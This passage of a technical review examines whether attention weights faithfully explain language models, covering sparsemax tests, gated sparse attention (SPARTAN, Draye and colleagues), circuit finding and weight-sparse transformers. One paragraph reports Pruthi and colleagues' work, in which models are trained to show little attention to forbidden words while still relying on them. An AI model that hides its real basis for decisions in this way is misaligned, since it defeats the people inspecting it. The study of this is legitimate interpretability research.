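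The improvement in the last column is real, but part of it follows automatically from how sparsemax works. A vector with zero weight adds nothing to the output, and a small change to it does not change its weight, so its gradient is zero or close to zero. Attention and importance therefore agree on every vector that sparsemax excludes. The result confirms that sparse attention identifies which vectors the last step used, but it remains uncertain which words contributed to those vectors.

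The two importance measures also give different results. For the softmax transformer on IMDb, attention has a correlation of 0.67 with gradients and 0.20 with leave-one-out, so gradients and leave-one-out can't both accurately measure what the model relied on. Meister and colleagues accept Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that such measures are not the ground truth. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) also say that methods for evaluating explanations are not yet mature.

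### Guessing the model's answer from a few words

Treviso and Martins got a more favourable result for sparse attention using a different test, which treats an explanation as a message. A classifier reads a text and gives an answer, an explainer picks a few words from the text, and a second reader, called the layperson, guesses the classifier's answer from those words alone. The score is the percentage of texts for which the guess matches the classifier's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

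The classifiers were recurrent networks with attention. The layperson was usually a simple linear model that received the words without their order and learned to guess from many such messages. Treviso and Martins kept it simple because a more powerful model might guess correctly even from bad explanations. They tested on four text classification datasets and on SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For SNLI, the layperson saw the whole second sentence and a few words from the first.

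| How the explainer chose the words | IMDb | SST | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Largest gradients | 86.3 | 79.4 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Erasing the most attended word repeatedly | 92.2 | 80.1 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Highest softmax weights | 93.1 | 84.2 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| Highest sparsemax weights | 93.3 | 85.2 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
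| All words with nonzero sparsemax weight | 93.2 | 85.2 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 82.0 |

The first five rows use messages of a fixed length, between four and ten words depending on the dataset. In the last row, sparsemax determines the length, which averaged 2.6 words on SST and 23.9 on Yelp. Not having to choose a length is an advantage of sparse attention, and it barely lowered the score.

The table is weaker evidence that sparsemax attention explains better than softmax attention. Treviso and Martins point out that scores are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier. The sparsemax rows come from a separately trained classifier, whose answers may be easier to guess. The fair comparison is among the first four rows, which share a softmax classifier. In those rows, attention beat gradients on every dataset.

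The advantage of sparsemax disappeared when people played the layperson. Two annotators saw the words selected from each of 200 texts per dataset, shown as a word cloud. With five words from a film review, their answers matched the classifier's 89.3 per cent of the time for softmax and 89.0 per cent for sparsemax. On SNLI, with four words, they matched 72.0 per cent of the time for softmax and 68.3 per cent for sparsemax.

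A high score is possible even if the classifier did not use the words in the message. Suppose a classifier decides a review is positive because of "superb", but the explainer sends "delightful", which also appears in the review. The layperson guesses correctly, although deleting "delightful" would not change the classifier's output. This is likely to happen often with film reviews, because a word that indicates the correct sentiment usually indicates the classifier's answer too. A linear model that counts words can identify the sentiment with 89 per cent accuracy, against 92 per cent for the classifier.

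In another experiment, Treviso and Martins optimised an explainer for the score directly by training it and a layperson together to maximise their success. The pair could have developed a code, such as sending "the" for every positive review and "of" for every negative one, much like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights punctuation when it is wrong. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins banned very common words and hid the classifier's answer from the explainer during most of the training. They also added a loss term that encouraged the explainer to follow the classifier's internal vectors.

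On film reviews, this explainer did best of all, with human readers matching the classifier 96.8 per cent of the time from an average of 2.7 words. On SNLI, the machine layperson matched the classifier 93.5 per cent of the time, but human readers did so only 58.0 per cent of the time. The explainer and the machine layperson may have learned associations that people don't share, despite the precautions.

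Treviso and Martins themselves treat the score as a measure of plausibility, but they argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, because words with zero weight drop out of the classifier's decision. This isn't quite right for their recurrent networks, where only the vector at that position drops out and the word may still affect the answer through the vectors of its neighbours. The influence measurements of Meister and colleagues suggest that this effect is large.

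### When the right segment is known

Disagreements about importance measures would matter less if we knew which part of the input determined the answer. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built a task where this is known. Each input is a mosaic of nine small photographs. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the model has to name which. The other eight show other things and don't affect the correct answer. During training, the model is given the correct label but not the position of the relevant photograph.

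Of these tests, this is the closest to attention on blocks, because each photograph has a single attention weight, which is its block mass. One network scores the nine photographs separately, the attention function turns the scores into weights, and a second network classifies the weighted average. No information passes between photographs before averaging, so the mixing problem that affects words doesn't arise.

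Pandey and colleagues measured how often the relevant photograph had the highest score, which would happen 11 per cent of the time by chance. They compared softmax with an entropy penalty, sparsemax, and spherical softmax, which squares each score and divides it by the sum of the squares. Hard attention passes on only one photograph. One version of the model averaged the images, and the other averaged vectors from a hidden layer of the scoring network.

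| Attention | Accuracy, images | Correct focus, images | Accuracy, hidden vectors | Correct focus, hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 86.5% |

Sparsemax improved correct focus by nearly 12 percentage points when the model averaged images, but not when it averaged hidden vectors, which is closer to how attention works in practice. On simpler artificial data, it made almost no difference in either case. The entropy penalty made attention sparser but did not consistently improve focus.

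Sparsity does not seem to explain these results. With hidden vectors, an average of 4.8 photographs received more than 1 per cent of the attention under spherical softmax, compared with 4.7 under softmax and 2.5 under sparsemax. Spherical softmax was about as diffuse as softmax, yet it found the right photograph more often than either softmax or sparsemax.

Pandey and colleagues also constructed cases in which an accurate model attends to the wrong segments. One case had three classes of relevant segment. The scoring network gave classes 1 and 3 higher scores than the irrelevant segments but gave class 2 lower scores, so when the answer was class 2, attention went mainly to irrelevant segments. The classifier learned to predict class 2 from an average of irrelevant segments, and it classified every input correctly. Its attention was correct for only about 67 per cent of inputs. The same simple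 networks could have represented a better solution, but training didn't find it.

A sparsity penalty would not necessarily correct this. It could concentrate attention on one irrelevant segment, and the classifier could still predict class 2 from that pattern. Replacing the segment with another irrelevant one would reveal the mistake, because the prediction would not change.

In another case, the classifier was powerful enough to recognise the answer from an even average of all nine segments, so training put little pressure on the scoring network to learn anything useful. The model again reached perfect accuracy while focusing on the correct segment for about 70 per cent of inputs.

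### Why a model may not need sharp attention

*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) examines how training can leave attention on irrelevant tokens. W_Q and W_K, which determine the attention weights, learn at the same time as W_V and W_O. If W_V and W_O learn quickly, they can cancel out irrelevant tokens, and the model no longer needs W_Q and W_K to direct attention away from them.

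One experiment tested whether attention points to the inputs that matter, using artificial texts from four classes. Some tokens occurred in only one class and so identified it, while others occurred in all four. When the four matrices were separate, as in an ordinary transformer, a one-layer model often predicted the class correctly even though its attention on the identifying tokens was weak.

To find out why, they fixed the share of attention on those tokens and trained only W_V and W_O. A share of 20 per cent was enough to bring the loss close to zero. Above 40 per cent, more attention hardly helped, so there was little pressure to sharpen it during training. When they merged W_V and W_O into one matrix, it trained more slowly, and the pressure to concentrate attention lasted longer.

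To fix this, they propose raising the learning rate of W_Q and W_K relative to that of W_V and W_O. On the artificial texts, this moved attention to the identifying tokens without reducing accuracy. They also ran experiments on hate speech, subject–verb agreement and question answering, using datasets that mark the relevant words. Changing the relative learning rates improved their indicators of interpretability, and predictions stayed about as good.

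This method sharpens attention without a penalty, by making the prediction loss depend on attention for longer. A group lasso on W_Q and W_K already tends to flatten attention, and it would also make the model rely more on W_V and W_O. The experiments also imply that sharper attention alone is not evidence in favor of a penalty, since a different learning rate may have the same effect.

### Later tests and the missing test of group penalties

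Other recent studies have tried to choose or train attention so that it better explains a model's predictions. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) leaves the transformer unchanged and searches for the combination of heads and layers whose attention does best on a faithfulness measure, a search that can be repeated for every text. The study concludes that attention can explain text classification well if particular heads and layers are selected, but the most thorough search is slow. Selecting attention by a faithfulness score guarantees a good result on that score, so the result has to be checked with a different measure.

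*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* changes the training instead, adding three terms to the classification loss and using the model's own ranking of important words as a training signal. Training takes 2.1 times as long. The method is meant to improve faithfulness directly, whereas a sparsity penalty improves it only if more concentrated attention is also more faithful.

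Accuracy cannot replace such a test, because a model can predict better without its attention explaining its predictions. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) regularised the attention of four language models (BERT, Pythia, ModernBERT and GPT-Neo) on 14 tasks each. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 model-task combinations, and only about ten of those improvements were consistent across repeated sampling of the runs.

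A model's depth may matter more than any penalty. Nguyen and colleagues compared classifiers with one, three and five LSTM layers below the attention layer. With more layers, attention agreed less with the words that people had highlighted, and neither an entropy penalty nor training on the highlights made up for it. This result is about plausibility, but the likely cause is that each added layer mixes more context into the vectors, which would affect faithfulness too.

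*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) varied weight decay, which acts much like a squared penalty on the trained weights, in a network that classifies scientific papers by their citation links. Faithfulness hardly changed between no weight decay and the strongest setting. This is only weak evidence about a group lasso in a language model, because the network attends to linked papers instead of words and weight decay does not remove groups of weights.

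None of these studies measures the faithfulness of attention trained with a group penalty. One could test this by training the same transformer with and without the penalty, to similar accuracy, and then separately deleting the most attended block and another block of the same length. If the penalty makes attention more faithful, the difference between the two deletions' effects on the output should be larger in the penalised model. A third model, trained without the penalty but with a higher learning rate for W_Q and W_K to sharpen its attention, would show whether the penalty improves faithfulness more than sharpening alone does.

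The test should also delete blocks from which the penalty has removed attention, because the model may still rely on them. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) marked certain words as forbidden, such as gendered words in biographies used to predict a person's occupation, and penalised the total attention on them. This is a penalty on block mass, with the forbidden words as the block. Attention on those words fell sharply with little loss of accuracy, but the models continued to rely on them.

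## Gates on single connections and smaller circuits

Attention penalties shrink weights without blocking information, so the classifiers that Pruthi and colleagues trained kept using words they hardly attended to. A closed gate does block information, but only along one edge. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) puts a learned gate on every edge of a small transformer. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, by Draye and colleagues, adapts the method to language models that are already trained. With more than 99 per cent of the gates closed, these models predicted text almost as well as before, and far fewer heads and edges accounted for their answers.

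### A gate on every edge

SPARTAN predicts how the objects in a scene will move. Each token stands for one object, such as a ball or a paddle, and attention carries the influence of one object on another. Lei and colleagues wanted to read from the model which objects influence which, and they argue that ordinary attention weights are a poor guide. If only the ball affects a paddle's next position, the model must put some weight on the ball, but that weight need not be the largest. It could be 5 per cent, with the other 95 per cent on objects whose values the later layers ignore. Anyone who counted only weights above 10 per cent as real influences would then miss the ball's influence.

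In SPARTAN, the gate between query i and key j is open (1) or closed (0). The model draws it at random, and the probability that it is open depends on the score s_ij before division by the temperature:

probability of an open gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_ij)).

The head computes its attention weights a_ij with softmax as usual and then multiplies each by its gate A_ij, so its output is

Σ_j A_ij a_ij v_j.

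Because the gates act after softmax, closing one removes that connection's weight without redistributing it to the other tokens. The table shows the output at "cold" in "The tea is cold" for several sets of open gates. The last column shows the output with an ordinary mask, which removes scores before softmax.

| Open gates | Output with gates | Output with a mask before softmax |
|---|---|---|
| All four | (5.8, 2.1) | (5.8, 2.1) |
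| "tea" and "cold" | (5.8, 2.1) | (7.3, 2.7) |
| "tea" | (5.8, 0) | (10, 0) |
| None | (0, 0) | Undefined |

An ordinary head can't produce the last row because its weights always sum to 1. A gated head can close all its gates and send nothing when its output wouldn't be useful, so it doesn't need an attention sink.

A closed gate also differs from a very small softmax weight because it makes the contribution exactly zero, however large the value vector. A softmax weight of 0.001 on a value vector of norm 50 still adds a vector of norm 0.05, which a later layer can amplify.

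Random draws make training difficult because a slightly higher score usually leaves the draw unchanged, giving no gradient. Lei and colleagues use a standard remedy, the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. Draye and colleagues compute the output with exact zeros and ones and use the smooth approximation only for the gradient.

### The penalty and the constraint

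The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of their probabilities of being open. In the example, the scores of 0, 4, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.50, 0.98, 0.73 and 0.88, so the query has 3.1 open gates on average. Lowering all four scores by 3 would reduce this average to 1.2 without changing the softmax weights. The gate for "tea" would then have a probability of 0.73, and the others 0.27 or less.

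The scores have to move apart for the gate of "tea" to be almost always open and the others almost always closed. With a score of 4 for "tea" and −4 for the others, the gates are open with probabilities of 98 and 2 per cent, and the softmax weight on "tea" rises from 58 to 95 per cent. The gap widens because the penalty pushes every score down, while the prediction loss counteracts this for the scores that matter for prediction. A group lasso on W_Q and W_K tends to narrow this gap instead.

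If the penalty is too strong, all gates close. Lei and colleagues therefore set a target for the prediction loss and let training adjust the balance. Draye and colleagues do the same, with the objective

expected number of open gates + κ × (prediction loss − target).

Training changes the model's weights to lower this sum and changes the multiplier κ to raise it. κ grows while the loss is above the target, which gives prediction more weight relative to closing gates, and shrinks once the loss is below it, which does the reverse. With a step size of 0.1 for κ, as in the GPT-2 run, a loss 0.1 above the target raises κ by 0.01 per step. When the larger model's loss suddenly jumped after about 100,000 steps, this mechanism reduced the pressure to close gates until the model recovered.

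Draye and colleagues add up the open gates in each layer, whereas Lei and colleagues count paths through all layers. Suppose one open gate in the first layer connects "Ana" to "She", and one in the second connects "She" to the last token. There are two open gates but three paths, because the path count includes the indirect route from "Ana" to the last token. It also includes the path from each token to itself. SPARTAN's penalty therefore discourages indirect influence too, while Draye and colleagues' language models can still collect information from several words at one position and pass it on through a single edge.

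Two of Lei and colleagues' test environments were simulations, so they could compare the learned connections with the true ones by counting the edges they would have to add or remove to turn one graph into the other. In a version of the video game Pong, SPARTAN's graphs were off by 1.5 edges on average and an ordinary transformer's by 6.4, even though they chose the attention cut-off that gave the ordinary transformer its best result. In a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the errors were 1.2 and 6.3. Prediction was slightly better with gates in both simulations. On real traffic data, removing vehicles that people had marked as irrelevant changed the ordinary transformer's error by 33 per cent and SPARTAN's by less than 22 per cent.

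These results are the best available evidence that sparse attention finds real dependencies, but the set-up made those dependencies easier to find. In the simulations, Lei and colleagues used the objects' true outlines to give the model each object as a separate token. In language, a token's vector soon contains information from other tokens, and nobody has a true graph of the dependencies to compare with the attention pattern.

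### From single edges to blocks

Both methods penalise each edge separately. Five open gates within one phrase add the same penalty as five spread over five phrases, so the penalty does not favour blocks.

The model could instead use one gate per block, comparing the query with the block's average key and making a single draw that opens or closes all the block's edges. Reading one five-token phrase would then require one open gate, while reading a word from each of five phrases would require five. The penalty would need a factor for block size, since otherwise a model could reduce it by using long blocks.

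Another option is to keep separate gates and apply the group lasso to their probabilities. With p_ij for the probability that gate ij is open, the penalty for query i would be

Σ_g √(Σ_j in g p_ij²).

The group lasso penalty for five gates that are certainly open is √5 ≈ 2.24 if they are all in one block and 5 if they are in five different blocks. Gate probabilities, unlike attention weights, don't have a fixed sum, so closing a block's gates lowers the total and the group lasso can select blocks.

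Neither Lei and colleagues nor Draye and colleagues tested a block version, and someone would still have to choose the blocks.

### Language models with most gates closed

Draye and colleagues started from GPT-2 and from OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They retrained all of GPT-2's weights, but for OLMo-7B they trained only a smaller set of added weights. Each run used one GPU.

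| Model | Tokens per text | Loss before | Target loss | Edges kept | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 7 days |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 14 days |

Reaching these targets raised perplexity by 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 4 per cent for OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original. In a preliminary test on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that kept about 0.4 per cent of its edges found a hidden fact 91.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.8 per cent for a version fine-tuned without gates.

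In a 64-token text, the causal mask allows each head 2,080 edges, so GPT-2's 144 heads have about 300,000. If the 0.22 per cent refers to these, about 660 remain, or about ten per token across all heads. More than nine in ten heads therefore have no remaining edges at a typical token. In OLMo-7B, the same calculation leaves about one edge per head per token.

The attention sink also mostly disappeared. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token rose after the early layers and stayed high. In the sparse version, it was concentrated in the first three layers and close to zero from layer 5 onward, as expected if heads no longer had spare attention to assign.

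In a toy experiment, Draye and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers, one ordinary and one sparse, to add two-digit numbers. Each had one head per layer, and both learned to add correctly. The ordinary model's attention was widely dispersed. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attended to the two digits above it, and a later layer attended to the carry only when there was one.

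### Finding circuits by activation patching

To find out which heads and edges produce an answer, Draye and colleagues used activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in one fact, such as these two from the paper:

- "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13"
- "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1301 to 13"

After the first prompt, a sensible continuation is a number above 63. After the second, almost any number will do. The experimenter runs the model on both and stores its internal vectors, then runs it on the first prompt again with one component's output replaced by what that component produced on the second. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it, the importance of a component is

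M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement),

where M measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the wrong ones. If M is 4 in the normal run and 1 after the replacement, the component's importance is 3. A component that responds in the same way to both prompts scores zero, however concentrated its attention is.

Draye and colleagues ranked the heads and edges by importance and defined the circuit as the smallest set of top-ranked ones that preserved 90 per cent of the preference for the right answer. This criterion is close to the one in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which calls a circuit faithful if removing every edge outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged.

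On a task that required GPT-2 to copy a repeated sequence, the circuit had 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. In the sparse model's heads, each token attended to a single earlier token at a fixed distance. The other tasks were the one with years, naming the person who receives something ("Mary gave a ball to"), and completing a function's documentation. Across these tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

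Patching gives stronger evidence than an attention map, because each component is included in the circuit only if patching it changed the answer. It identifies which parts of the model carried the information, whereas the tests on text classifiers deleted words to find which inputs mattered.

Some of the reduction in edges is automatic, though, because no circuit can include a closed edge. A model with 660 open edges cannot contain a circuit with thousands of edges. Heads without open edges are excluded for the same reason. It would help to know how small the circuits become in a model with equally few open edges chosen at random.

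That control matters because a model can adapt to almost any pattern of gates. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, trained a 31-million-parameter transformer jointly with gates that scaled its attention weights. Perplexity was 48.7 with learned gates, 49.8 with gates fixed at random values, and 37.3 without gates. In a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the attention layers frozen, perplexity was 10.7 with learned gates and 42.3 with random ones. The gap narrowed to 10.5 against 17.4 when 8 of the 28 attention layers could adapt.

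Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 for 1.2 million steps, which left plenty of time for such adaptation. But their gates work differently, and their models stayed close to the original loss, while those of Aquino-Michaels did not when trained from scratch with gates. A randomly gated model might therefore never reach the target loss. If it did, and its circuits were equally small, they would be small because almost all edges were closed, not because the right ones had been found. Even then, a closed gate would prove that nothing passed along that edge.

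### Tracing an answer through features

Patching identifies heads and edges but not the information they carry. To study that information, Draye and colleagues built attribution graphs. They first trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate GPT-2's feed-forward networks. Its units, called features, are active on few tokens and often respond to something a person can name, such as words for large size. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how strongly each one contributed to later features and to the answer.

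When two features are at different tokens, attention has to carry the influence between them. To measure how much influence passes through a head or edge, Draye and colleagues computed the total, subtracted what remained when they left that component out, and ranked the components by the difference. On average over ten prompts, the sparse GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90 per cent of the influence. The calculation also took minutes instead of hours, because closed edges need no calculation.

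The main example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model completes with "small". In the sparse model, five heads in the late layers carried 80 per cent of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer. All five connected the last token to the token "large". In the original model, it took more than forty heads to carry the same share.

The features also indicated why the heads attended there. The queries at the last token came mainly from features for bracketed or quoted words. The keys at "large" came from features for size and features for opposites. The word "opposite" is two tokens earlier, so earlier layers must have brought that information to "large". The five edges alone would show that the model had used "large", but not that it had already combined the word with the instruction to reverse it.

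The transcoder only approximates the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that a sparse replacement can give the same outputs by a different mechanism, much as two sorting algorithms give the same list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found a case of this in a small logical model whose workings were known, where the transcoder turned a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. A direct link from "large" to "small" could be such a shortcut. Experimenters can patch the five edges in the model itself, so the claim that attention carries the information from "large" to the last token is easier to trust than the account of what the features do on either side, which needs more checking.

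### Which model the circuit describes

A small circuit in the sparse GPT-2 explains that model, but may not explain the original GPT-2. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two models on two tasks and found that 40 to 50 per cent were the same. For edges, the overlap was only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. They say this is expected because they wanted training to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it. An auditor investigating a decision by the original model therefore can't rely on the sparse model's circuit. This problem would not arise if a company used the sparse model in its product.

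Even the figure of 40 to 50 per cent is uncertain, because such overlaps depend on how they are measured. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared circuits in ordinary and sparse models that predict steps in formal proofs. The models seemed to share many heads when a fixed rule chose between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when the choice was random.

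A similar loss also doesn't show that two models work alike. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed the 30 per cent of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons with the smallest weights. The model kept all 26 heads of a well-studied circuit for naming the right person, but the heads that should have promoted the correct name now worked against it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7 per cent of the time. Yet its perplexity was 74.6, much better than the 140.1 of a model that had lost random heads. Draye and colleagues kept the loss far closer to the original than Faumi did, but an average over ordinary text can still hide a change in how a model does one task.

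No one appears to have repeated their experiment as of early December 2026. The closest follow-up is *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which retrained models to use fewer connections for one behaviour at a time. These connections run between whole heads and feed-forward networks, not between tokens. Each round removes the least important connections and trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining ones reproduce the original model's predicted probabilities. The method undoes the removal if accuracy or general prediction suffers too much.

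Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those a leading search method found in the unchanged models. When Senthil Kumar ran the same procedure without retraining, the circuits were larger in 29 of 32 cases. Small circuits of this kind are therefore mostly a product of retraining rather than already present in the original models.

Retrained circuits can still carry some information about the original model. In 10 of the 11 cases that allowed a comparison, the retrained circuit predicted the original model's errors better than a circuit of the same size taken from the original. On the task of naming the right person, the retrained circuit kept 24 heads, and earlier research had documented the roles of 17 of them. The same test could be run on Draye and colleagues' models, although they were trained to reach a low loss on text in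 general, not to match the original's answers.

Small circuits can also be tested exhaustively. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, so an experimenter can test every one to see whether a smaller circuit would do. A circuit of 400 edges has more than 10^120 subsets, which is too many to test. Senthil Kumar ran the exhaustive test on 19 circuits and found that 11 could not be made smaller.

Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour. Their gates affect only attention, so the feed-forward networks remain as dense as before, and knowing that "large" reached the last token through five heads does not explain how the model represents size. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Draye co-wrote, is favourable to the method and suggests that much of ordinary attention may be redundant noise. It describes the need to fine-tune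 an already trained model as the main limitation.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse attention

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the weights sparse instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained new models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and raised the sparsity gradually. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. Like the edge gates, this method removes individual connections, whereas a group lasso removes whole groups of weights.

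For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well with every part of the model outside the circuit fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

| | Sparse attention edges | Sparse weights |
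|---|---|---|
| What is zero | Over 99% of query-key edges, different for each text | Up to 99.9% of weights, the same for every text |
| Starting point | Trained models of up to 7 billion parameters | New models, trained from scratch |
| What counts as an edge in a circuit | A link between two tokens in one head | One nonzero weight |
| Reduction in circuit edges | 5.4 to 97 times | About 16 times |
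| Cost | 7 to 14 days on one GPU | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model of equal ability |

Because an edge is a different thing in each method, the reductions in the table don't show which method gives simpler explanations. The weight-sparse circuits are more detailed. One of them, with only nine edges, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early feed-forward layer flags each opening quotation mark and records its type. A later head uses the flag as a key and the type as a value, so it attends from the last token to the opening mark and copies the type.

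Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits to see whether they could understand them. One circuit counts how deeply a list is nested. Its first head has queries close to zero, so it attends almost evenly to the whole text and outputs the average of a value that marks opening brackets. A second head detects whether that average is high enough to indicate a nested list. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model miss a bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

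An attention map of that first head would be nearly blank, yet the head is among the best understood in these studies. A head can therefore be understood without concentrated attention if someone can trace what the values contain and what later layers do with their average.

However, the search for circuits can go wrong by finding one for a task the model had no reason to learn. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits in most cases, then invented a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy. The equivalent circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about ten parts.

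In a circuit for the real pronoun task, the search deleted all the queries and keys of an attention head. In the full model, this head attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, it attended evenly to everything but still worked, because its remaining values were large only at names. Drori also searched for a circuit 100 times on prompts that mentioned a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely on prompts with two people of the same gender, where the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. Drori set deleted parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Drori blames the search method for these problems, not sparse training.

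Draye and colleagues ranked components by their measured effects instead of training a search to get the right answer from as few parts as possible, which left less room for this error. Their circuits still need the same checks of whether they work on prompts that differ from those used to find them and whether the kept heads attend as they do in the full model.

Much also remains unexplained in models with sparse weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short description of when a given weight matters, then tested the description on new text. The descriptions held up for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models and 10 per cent in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models.

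Scale is the larger obstacle. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect such models never to be as efficient as ordinary ones. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed unstable training and scalability as the method's main limitations. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), a test bed for interpretability research, has only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories.

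To get around this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the internal vectors of each into those of the other. They changed the channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A second attempt, on a different task, had a weaker effect. Draye and colleagues have no such link between their sparse models and the originals. Building one would directly test whether a sparse circuit also explains the model it came from.
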